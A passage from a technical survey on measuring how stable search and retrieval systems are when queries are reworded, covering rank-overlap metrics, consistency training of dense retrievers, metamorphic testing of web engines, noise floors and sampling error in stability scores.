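Tan and Clarke tested the measure on systems that had competed in a 2005 evaluation with 50 topics. Across 703 pairs of systems, pairs with a larger MED for nDCG@20 tended to have a larger actual difference in nDCG@20. The MED values were much higher than the actual differences, but moved closer to them as the researchers added relevance labels. In four research groups, systems that searched with a topic's short title returned results more similar to one another than to the results of systems that searched with its one-sentence description.

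Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2015), in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*, applied MED to search pipelines. They compared a slow, thorough ranker's results with and without a fast filter that first cut down the candidates. To avoid nDCG's problem, they used scores that don't depend on unseen relevant documents. One was rank-biased precision, which gives a relevant document at rank i a weight of (1 − p) × p^(i−1), the weights used in RBO. If a filter removes the documents at ranks 4, 7 and 11, rank-biased precision with p = 0.8 can fall by at most 0.2 × (0.8³ + 0.8⁶ + 0.8¹⁰) = 0.176.

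On 50 queries from 2010, filters with a higher MED gave less accurate final results. On 50 queries from 2012, this link was weaker. Every filter changed the results noticeably, but the best ones made them more accurate than the unfiltered system's. The researchers warn that with their method "poor end-to-end performance cannot be detected", because it treats the unfiltered ranking as the standard. A stability score also uses the clean list as its standard, so it cannot detect that the clean list was inaccurate.

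### Stable but useless systems

A search system that returns the same ten documents for every query has a top-1 retention, overlap and RBO of 1, and a MED of 0 for every accuracy score, but those documents will rarely answer the user's query. Perfect stability therefore guarantees that editing the query will not change accuracy, but not that accuracy is high.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee stability either, because an edit can replace every relevant page in the list with another relevant one.

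Accuracy does force some stability when relevant documents are scarce. Suppose recall at k is r for the clean query and r′ for the edited one. The lists then contain rR and r′R relevant documents, but only R exist, so the lists must share at least (r + r′ − 1) × R of them. Dividing by k gives

overlap@k ≥ (r + r′ − 1) × R / k

Edit 1 keeps recall at 5 at 1, so its overlap must be at least 2/5. It is actually 3/5.

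The same reasoning applies to the first result when each query has exactly one relevant document. If precision at 1 is 0.95 on both clean and edited queries, top-1 retention is at least 0.90. If precision at 1 is 0.23 on both, the formula gives a negative number, so the first result could be stable or unstable.

### Training a retriever to be stable

Campese and colleagues trained a dense retriever in several ways and measured its stability and clean accuracy. They started from MPNet, which has about 100 million parameters, and used Phi-3, a small language model, to write up to ten rewordings of each query. They measured accuracy only on the original test queries and used the rewordings of those queries only to calculate RBO@5.

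The new training method, a consistency loss, adds two penalties to the usual training objective, which pushes the right document above wrong ones. The first penalizes differences between the vectors for two wordings of the same query. The second penalizes changes in the score gap between the right document and a wrong one when the wording changes.

| System | nDCG@10, MS MARCO | RBO@5, MS MARCO | nDCG@10, NQ | RBO@5, NQ |
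|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.88 | 0.42 | 46.53 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 41.51 | 0.46 | 52.16 | 0.54 |
| Plus rewordings as extra training data | 40.05 | 0.59 | 53.00 | 0.66 |
| Plus training on query similarity | 41.31 | 0.51 | 53.42 | 0.59 |
| Plus consistency loss | 41.98 | 0.60 | 53.85 | 0.70 |
| Plus consistency loss and rewordings | 41.43 | 0.63 | 53.73 | 0.71 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 40.08 | 0.46 | 44.89 | 0.65 |
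| BM25 | 33.19 | 0.22 | 30.55 | 0.40 |

On MS MARCO, adding the rewordings as training data raised RBO from 0.46 to 0.59 but lowered nDCG@10 from 41.51 to 40.05. The consistency loss raised both, to 0.60 and 41.98. The accuracy gain is under half a point, though larger than the variation between training runs, while the stability gain is large. Combining the two methods gave the most stable retriever on both datasets, but it was less accurate on both than the one trained with the consistency loss alone.

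Accuracy can also rise while stability falls. Fine-tuning on NQ added 5.6 points of nDCG@10 and slightly lowered RBO. The effect was far stronger in ModernBERT, another language model that the researchers turned into a retriever. Fine-tuning raised its nDCG@10 on NQ from 37.6 to 50.4 and lowered its RBO from 0.58 to 0.15.

A second test confirms that ModernBERT's results scattered. The researchers had a slower model pick the best document from the top 50 results for each original query, then checked how often that document was still in the top 50 for the rewordings. Fine-tuning cut this rate from 59.3% to 11.8%. An engineer who looked only at stability would have rejected the more accurate retriever, but the fine-tuned model may do badly on rewordings, which a clean score does not measure.

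Testing the two penalties separately on NQ helps explain the pattern. Pulling the vectors of different wordings together raised RBO to 0.66, but nDCG@10 was 51.63, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Keeping the margins equal gave an nDCG@10 of 53.22 but an RBO of only 0.57. Most of the stability came from the first penalty, which did not improve accuracy. This makes sense because a model can satisfy that penalty by ignoring differences between queries. In the extreme case, the model gives every query the same vector, as in the useless system described above.

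Stability and accuracy tend to go together across the whole table. The rank correlation between the eight systems' RBO and nDCG@10 scores is 0.68 on MS MARCO and 0.76 on NQ. Without BM25, which is last on every measure, the correlations are 0.52 and 0.64. This is weak evidence about retrievers in general, because six of the eight systems are versions of one model, four of them trained specifically to handle rewordings. Campese and colleagues say that the improvement in ranking overlap did not translate directly into relevance.

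### Brittle retrievers that stay ahead

A retriever that loses a lot of accuracy after an edit can still be the better choice. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* tested four retrievers on edited queries from BRIGHT, the benchmark of hard questions. The table gives nDCG@10 for three of them after synonym replacement, along with the retention ratio, which is the edited score divided by the clean score.

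| Retriever | Clean | After synonym replacement | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 18.7 | 0.78 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 1.05 |
| BGE | 13.7 | About 13.4 | About 0.98 |

ReasonIR, a model trained for questions that need reasoning, lost more than a fifth of its score on the edited queries, while BGE, a small general-purpose model, lost almost nothing. ReasonIR still scored about five points higher than BGE on those queries. BGE would overtake it only if ReasonIR's retention ratio fell below about 0.56.

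The comparison with GTE-Qwen2 is closer, with ReasonIR leading by 0.8 points on clean queries and trailing by 5.8 on edited ones. If a share x of users' queries resembled the edited ones, ReasonIR would average 24.1 − 5.4x and GTE-Qwen2 23.3 + 1.2x, so GTE-Qwen2 would have the higher average once x exceeded about 12%. Clean scores alone would have favoured ReasonIR, although BGE would have ranked above ReasonIR on retention ratio.

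ReasonIR's loss is surprising because the edits replaced only one to three words, and the average query on every BRIGHT task is more than 90 tokens long. The researchers suspect that training on carefully structured questions made ReasonIR sensitive to unusual wording. They didn't test this, and some of the synonyms may have changed the query's meaning. Synonyms did similar damage to the retrievers Li and colleagues tested on MS MARCO, but MS MARCO's queries are far shorter.

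GTE-Qwen2's improvement shows that the clean query isn't necessarily the best wording. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature*, Prajapati, Atilla and Sac (2026) used a language model to rewrite 50 expert queries in three styles and scored each version with the original relevance labels. Shorter, keyword-style versions raised nDCG@10 for three of four systems, by 8.8%, 3.0% and 1.6%. Conversational and semi-technical versions lowered it for all four. The system that gained 8.8% reached 0.737. The fourth system, which combined keyword and dense search, lost accuracy on the keyword-style versions but still scored 0.808. A stability score that doesn't use relevance labels would count these gains as instability.

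### Predicting which queries will fail

Researchers can use stability to compare systems, or to compare queries within one system and find those it probably answers badly. They call the second use query performance prediction. The idea is that if a tiny disturbance reshuffles a query's results, the system had little basis for ranking those documents above others.

Arabzadeh, Hamidi Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Perturbations for Estimating Query Difficulty in Dense Retrievers*, tested whether unstable results indicate a difficult query, without editing any text. They added random noise to each query's vector, searched again and computed the RBO between the two result lists. They treated a low RBO as a prediction that the query was difficult, then measured how well these predictions correlated with the queries' actual accuracy scores.

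For the retriever S-BERT, the correlation was 0.335 on 6,980 MS MARCO queries, 0.683 on 43 queries from the 2019 TREC evaluation and 0.390 on 53 queries from 2020. For ANCE, another dense retriever, the correlations on the same query sets were 0.296, 0.528 and 0.443. The method beat most of the 14 alternatives tested, including several that need labelled training data. The best of those had a correlation of 0.292 with S-BERT's scores on MS MARCO.

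These correlations are useful but not strong. Their squares show that a straight-line prediction would explain 11% of the variation in accuracy for S-BERT on MS MARCO and 47% on the 2019 queries. The second figure is uncertain, because with 43 queries a correlation of 0.683 has a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.82. The MS MARCO figure may be too low, because a query with one labelled passage gets a noisy accuracy score, and noise lowers the correlation.

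The first result's score is an even simpler predictor, but it performs poorly. The BRIGHT study measured how often a successful query, meaning one that found a relevant document in the top ten, had a higher top score than a failed query. The 14 retrievers ranged from 53% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and BM25 did best.

Low stability can also mean that a query is easy. Campese and colleagues selected MS MARCO queries for which the scores of the 1st and 50th results differed by less than 0.1. For their fine-tuned retriever, the RBO between the results for original and reworded queries was 0.17 on this subset, compared with 0.46 on all test queries. One of their examples asks which constitutional amendment gave American women the vote. Thousands of pages could answer that question, although they describe these queries as complex information needs. The retriever may have had trouble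 choosing among good passages, in which case any of them would satisfy a user.

### Emptying the result list

A stability measure can also be misleading about which system an attacker has damaged more. In *QAIR*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked image search engines by making small changes to the query picture, guided only by the returned results. They counted an attack as successful if none of the original top 16 results remained in the new top 16, so this success rate needs no labels. They also measured recall at 1, the share of queries whose first result showed the right class of object, which is the same as precision at 1. The table shows three of the models they attacked, using 100 test pictures of birds.

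| Model and training method | Attack success | Recall at 1, before | Recall at 1, after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, hard mining | 27% | 0.66 | 0.12 | 82% |
| DenseNet121, contrastive | 70% | 0.66 | 0.10 | 85% |
| BN-Inception, hard mining | 64% | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% |

The two DenseNet121 models lost almost the same amount of accuracy, although the attack succeeded more than twice as often on one of them. BN-Inception kept the most accuracy, but the attack succeeded much more often on it than on the first DenseNet121 model.

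The disagreement arises because an attack counts as a failure if even one picture survives in the top 16. The limit on precision at 1 better reflects what happened to the first DenseNet121 model. Its recall at 1 fell by 0.54, so at least 54% of the queries lost their original first result, twice the share that counted as successful attacks.

An advantage of the label-free rate is that it works on a system whose collection nobody outside the company can label. The researchers attacked Bing's image search with 1,000 pictures and reported 98% success after an average of 33 searches per picture. Their definition of the attack assumes that the system "behaves well" beforehand, meaning that the original results were good. Without labels, the 98% measures how often the results changed completely, and the loss of accuracy is unknown.

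### Consistency as a proxy for accuracy

Campese and colleagues cite earlier work that treats consistency as a proxy for performance, and they describe low sensitivity to wording as proportional to high accuracy. If this held generally, engineers could rank search systems by their consistency without paying for labels. The earlier work studied language models answering questions, where the evidence is mixed.

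Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. They compared each model's accuracy with the share of questions for which it chose the same answer every time. The correlation between the two was +0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent small models tended to be less accurate.

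The lower limit on stability derived above may explain this. The most accurate model in the study averaged 87%. Because a multiple-choice question has one right answer, a model that is right 87% of the time on each of two wordings must give the same answer to at least 74% of the questions. Accuracy of 24% guarantees no minimum agreement. Six of the small models averaged 24%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options, and their scores were almost identical on all six benchmarks. This would be expected if each model picked the same option number every time. They would then be perfectly consistent, like the search engine that always returns the same ten documents.

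A label-free comparison of retrieved documents can also greatly overestimate how much a query edit harms the final answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) examined systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. Paraphrasing a question often brought back different documents, but average accuracy stayed about the same. The model may have found the answer in other passages or already known it, and accuracy may have risen on some questions while falling on others.

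The claim has not yet been properly tested for search. A proper test would need many independently built retrievers, with RBO or overlap computed on the same edits and accuracy measured on well-labelled queries. It should exclude retrievers trained to be consistent, because that training can raise consistency without improving accuracy, as it did on MS MARCO.

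## What a stability score says about reliability

Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that a system works as required under stated conditions. For software that answers requests, one standard measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a given request goes wrong. A stability score looks like a measurement of this kind. If a search system keeps the same first result for 90% of reworded queries, it seems to fail on one in ten. This inference needs four premises:

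1. The edits in the test match the wording that the system meets in use.
2. The results should not change after these edits.
3. A changed list harms the user.
4. The test measures the score precisely.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion covers only the failures that rewording causes, because a stable system can still return wrong results for every wording of a query.

### Test edits and real queries

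The stated conditions for a search system include the mix of queries that people send, which software testers call the operational profile. Typos generated by a software library have no known relation to that mix. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, people's rewrites of questions were much shorter than machine-made rewrites of the same questions. Even the human rewrites were not quite natural, because the 12 volunteers were language-technology researchers who saw each question and its answer before rewriting it.

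The mix of edit types can change the overall stability score considerably. Suppose top-1 retention is 0.85 for typos and 0.70 for paraphrases. The overall score is 0.835 with nine typos for every paraphrase, but 0.715 with nine paraphrases for every typo. Reporting a separate score for each edit type lets readers apply their own weights.

A more basic objection is that a random sample of logged queries already contains misspellings and odd phrasings in the proportions users type them. If that sample has relevance labels, the search system's accuracy on it estimates reliability directly, without any edits. Stability is still useful when the log is unlabelled, or when the wording of queries is about to change, for instance because a company is opening its search to people who write English as a second language.

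A worst-case stability score describes what could happen within an edit budget. Turning it into a probability of failure would require knowing how often somebody attacks, and there is no typical mix of attacker queries for a test to match. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that its test conditions do not estimate how often real attacks happen. That study planted documents instead of editing queries, but the same limit applies to adversarial edits.

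### Results that ought to stay the same

Even careful paraphrasing can change a question's meaning. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* used a language model to paraphrase questions from HotpotQA. The system under test answered 37.0% of the original questions exactly right, compared with 36.4% of the paraphrases written with access to the correct answer and 27.4% of those written without it. One paraphrase turned a question about a person's nationality into one about their ethnic background. An evaluator without the answers could have mistaken much of the 9.6-point drop for instability.

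One solution is to test only relations that must hold. Software testers developed this approach, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester may not know the sine of 55.5 degrees but does know that it equals the sine of 415.5 degrees, so a program that returns 0.824 for one and 0.818 for the other contains a fault.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Functional Testing of Online Search Services*, applied the idea to web search, where nobody can check the results against the whole internet. They reported that Google, Yahoo! and Live Search sometimes failed to find pages in their own collections or ranked pages inconsistently. Zhou, Xiang and Chen (2016), in *Metamorphic testing for software quality assessment*, tested Google, Bing, Chinese Bing and Baidu. The figures below come from Xiang's 2015 thesis on the same four engines, *On automatic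 testing of web search engines*, which involved more than 50 million queries over nine months.

One of Xiang's tests starts with a query that returns fewer than 20 pages, then repeats it with a restriction to the internet domain of one of those pages, such as ".com", and that page must still appear. Another test swaps the words in a two-word query, such as "Seoul traffic", and computes the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of top 50 results.

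| Engine | Pages missing, English queries | Pages missing, Chinese queries | Jaccard@50 after word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0.91 |
| Bing | 4.9% | 8.1% | 0.52 |
| Chinese Bing | 6.1% | 5.6% | 0.54 |
| Baidu | 15.4% | 5.2% | 0.53 |

Xiang counts a missing page as a failure because, according to the engines' manuals, the restriction will work. A low score after a word swap is only an anomaly, since word order can carry meaning. Some anomalies were still hard to defend. On 13 January 2014, Bing returned 25 results for "Seoul traffic" and none for "traffic Seoul". Six weeks later, the two queries shared 36 of their top 50 results.

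The missing-page test avoids the objection about changed meaning, but its queries hardly resemble ordinary searches, because they were random dictionary words combined until few pages matched. The results also depend on the operational profile. Baidu was by far the worst engine for English queries but about as good as Google for Chinese ones. These figures describe the engines of 2014 and 2015, not their current versions.

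### Effects on generated answers

A changed list may be as good as the old one or better, as edit 1 shows. When a language model reads the results, an evaluator can check for harm by comparing the model's answers from the two lists.

*Improving Consistency* measured this with Llama 3.1 8B and a dense retriever that supplied five passages per question. The passages retrieved for paraphrases of the same question had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.27 to 0.52, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.43 for both edits in the example. Yet exact-match accuracy went from 56.0% on the original questions to 55.0% on the paraphrases for TriviaQA, from 37.0% to 36.4% for HotpotQA, and from 8.0% to 8.3% for MuSiQue. The largest drop among the short-answer datasets was 2.1 points. The scores for original questions are all whole percentages, which suggests only about 100 questions per dataset, so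 a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

The answers changed more than their accuracy did. The researchers sorted questions from Natural Questions by how similar the retrieved passages were across paraphrases, and had another language model judge whether pairs of answers gave the same information. They then repeated the test with the same passages for every paraphrase.

| Jaccard similarity of passages | Share of questions | Answers agree, each paraphrase with its own passages | Answers agree, same passages for all |
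|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% |

Where paraphrases retrieved mostly different passages, giving them the same ones raised answer agreement by 25.5 points, so changed passages did change answers. But almost a third of answer pairs disagreed even with identical passages, and two different answers to an open-ended question can both be right. Whether disagreement is harmful depends on the use. For example, a bank may have a problem if its assistant gives two customers different instructions for closing an account, even if both sets work.

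Small changes in the retrieved passages may not affect a system's output. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran a system that retrieves six passages and then labels a medical device as satisfying a requirement, not satisfying it, or impossible to judge. Moving the system to a different type of graphics processor changed the retrieved passages, and so the prompt, for 126 of 776 assessments. The label changed in only 4 of these 126 (3%), compared with 30 of the 650 assessments whose prompts were identical (5%). The processor change altered the vectors only slightly, so a query edit would probably replace passages that matter more than the ones replaced here.

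*How You Ask Matters!* found much more damage in adaptive systems, which decide when to search. The researchers took 500 questions from each of six datasets and used software to make six altered versions of each question. Volunteers also rewrote 100 questions per dataset in two ways each. Their rewrites reversed the decision to search in up to 55% of cases with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

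That figure appears to count a question if either of its two rewrites reversed the decision, so the rate for a single rewrite could be as low as 27.5%. Random variation in the model's output explains little of it. On SQuAD, the rate was 44.6% with the randomness setting at 0 and 45.5% at the researchers' usual setting. A reversed decision does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because a model may know the answer without searching. The table gives the share of answers that contained the correct phrase on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with Contriever as the retriever.

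| Model | What triggers a search | Original | Human rewrites | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Signs of low confidence | 37.6% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own plan | 20.2% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Signs of low confidence | 26.6% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| QwQ-32B | The model's own plan | 59.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |

The scores for the original questions seem to cover all 500, but people rewrote only 100 of them, so the choice of questions may explain part of the gap. The spelling errors covered all 500 and lowered scores by a similar amount.

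Two differences may explain why accuracy fell here and barely moved in the other study. People wrote these rewrites, whereas a language model that knew the answer wrote most of the paraphrases in *Improving Consistency*. Adaptive systems also search several times, and each search depends on the previous one. In one example, the model looked up a director's birth year when given the original question, but searched for an unrelated Korean film when given the rewrite.

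An edit can affect the answer through the language model as well as through retrieval, because the model also reads the edited question. For the systems that plan their own searches, the correlation between failed searches and the change in accuracy was only 0.20 in magnitude. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin and colleagues also tested models without a retriever. Typos lowered accuracy sharply when the models had no passages, but the models mostly recovered when given only correct passages, especially if the typos affected only 10% of the words. This suggests that typos do much of their harm by making retrieval worse.

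An evaluator can estimate the harm directly by labelling a sample of the changed results. Let S be top-1 retention, h the share of changed first results that went from relevant to irrelevant, and g the share that went the other way. Then

change in precision at 1 = (1 − S) × (g − h)

With a retention of 0.90, h at 0.4 and g at 0.1, precision at 1 falls by 0.03, whereas counting every change as a failure would give a fall of 0.10. An overly strict definition of failure can distort the result even further. Sung and colleagues count a search as safe only if the top ten contain a relevant document and no planted one. On one dataset, planting five documents per query cut the share of safe searches from 66.3% to 0% for a retriever that combines two methods, although 54.7% of searches still returned a relevant document.

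### The noise floor

A search system can return different results for the same query. The size of this variation is the noise floor, and a stability score that doesn't correct for it includes changes that the edits didn't cause.

Approximate search is one source of instability. Suzuki ran 33 queries over 4,977 passages, rebuilt or altered the index in several ways, and counted how many queries kept the same top six results in the same order.

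| Change to the index | hnswlib, approximate | Elasticsearch, approximate | Elasticsearch, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rebuild | 33 | 30 | 33 |
| Documents added in reverse order | 5 | 26 | 33 |
| Three partitions instead of one | Not tested | 27 | 3 |

An exact search gave the same results for all 33 queries every time. BM25's results changed when Suzuki split the index into partitions, probably because Elasticsearch by default counts word frequencies separately in each one. According to *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking*, indexing with multiple threads can also change keyword search results, because it adds documents in an unpredictable order, which changes how the system breaks tied scores.

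Rebuilding an index can also affect accuracy scores. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (2024) reports that approximate search with compressed vectors lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 0.017 and a maximum of 0.024 over five trials. Chance variation between index builds can therefore hide or create a small difference between two retrievers.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* that repeated approximate searches of an unchanged index can return identical results. Adding documents changed the results much more. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents and reran the queries. Top-50 overlap was about 0.80 for all three types of index. This is the expected overlap if the new documents resembled the old ones, because they made up 20% of the enlarged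 collection and would fill about 20% of each list. The old documents that stayed in the top 50 kept their relative order.

Personalisation adds more variation on public search engines, which may adapt results to a signed-in user's earlier searches. Xiang signed out of all accounts, and limited the effect of changes on the web by comparing engines only on hours when all of them had been tested.

Generated answers have their own noise floor, since they can vary even when the prompt is unchanged. Suzuki sent the same 49 prompts, each with its retrieved passages, to 14 commercial language-model services five times in one day. The label varied for 0 to 7 of the prompts, depending on the service. In a related test with longer prompts, one model gave the same label all day and a different one the next day for one or two prompts, so repeats on a single day can miss some variation.

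To measure the noise floor, an evaluator can send each clean query twice, with the same delay as between the clean and edited queries. If the first result stays the same for 98% of the repeats and 90% of the edits, and noise and edits act independently, the edits alone would preserve the first result for about 0.90 / 0.98, or 92%, of queries. For a worst-case score over ten edits, the matching noise floor is the share of queries that keep their first result through ten repeats.

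### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the queries that a system will receive. If the evaluator draws n queries at random and measures a share s, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

A top-1 retention of 90% over 500 queries has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true value is probably between 87.4% and 92.6%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,460 queries.

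The margin-of-error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 500 queries keep their first result, it gives a margin of zero, although the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%. Repeats of a single query are weak evidence too. Suzuki points out that if a query's results had a 45% chance of changing on each run, five runs would still be identical about 5% of the time, so five identical runs rule out only chances above 45%.

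Testing several edits of each query produces more data but less information than the number of pairs suggests. Because some queries are more fragile than others, a second edit partly repeats what the first one showed. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two edits of the same query, m edits of each of n queries are worth about

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent pairs. With 500 queries, ten edits each and a ρ of 0.3, the 5,000 pairs are worth about 1,350. The margin at 90% retention is then 1.6 points, not the 0.8 that 5,000 independent pairs would give. Adding more edits can never bring the margin below 1.4 points, because the 500 queries remain the same. Xiang's word-swap test is an extreme case. It produced 372,640 pairs per engine by repeating the same 680 pairs every hour for 548 hours, which gives a detailed picture of those 680 pairs and says little about other queries.

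The simplest remedy is to treat the query as the unit of resampling. The evaluator draws 500 queries from the test set at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the edits of each query together and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. Sung and colleagues resampled whole queries. Suzuki resampled 70 prompts as if they were independent, although they came from 49 combinations of device and requirement, and lists this as a limitation.

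Comparing two systems query by query on the same queries is more precise than comparing two separate percentages. Suppose system A keeps its first result on 450 of 500 queries and system B on 460. If 30 queries keep their first result only under B and 20 only under A, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.8, which is too small to show which system is more stable. Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the margin to 3.5.

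### A reporting example

The report below covers an imaginary help-desk search system that passes five documents to a language model. All the numbers are invented, and the margins of error are at 95% confidence.

| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Queries | 500, drawn at random from one month's log |
| Edit set | Five one-letter typos and five paraphrases per query |
| Edit budget | One edit at a time, ten tries per query, no access to scores |
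| Validity check | A person read all 5,000 edits and replaced those that changed the question |
| Cut-off | k = 5 |
| Top-1 retention, average | 0.90 ± 0.016 |
| Top-1 retention, worst of ten edits | 0.64 ± 0.042 |
| Overlap@5, average | 0.84 |
| Noise floor, top-1 retention | 0.98 on average, 0.95 through all ten repeats |
| Noise floor, overlap@5 | 0.99 |
| Precision at 1, clean queries | 0.62 ± 0.043 |
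| Precision at 1, edited queries, average | 0.57 |
| Recall@5, clean and edited | 0.80 and 0.77 |

Checking the validity of the edits would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per edit. Ordinary variation accounts for about two of the ten points of lost retention. The worst-case figure is 0.64, so an attacker with ten tries could change the first result for about a third of queries. Repeats alone would give 0.95. Precision at 1 fell by 0.05, half the largest drop that the lost retention could cause, so some changes were harmless or even improved the results.

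If reliability means returning a relevant first result, the system's estimated reliability in ordinary use is 0.62, because the queries come straight from the log. It would fall to about 0.57 if users' wording came to resemble the test edits. The stability score of 0.90 measures how often two wordings lead to the same first result. A buyer who mistook it for reliability would expect nine relevant first results in ten and get about six.
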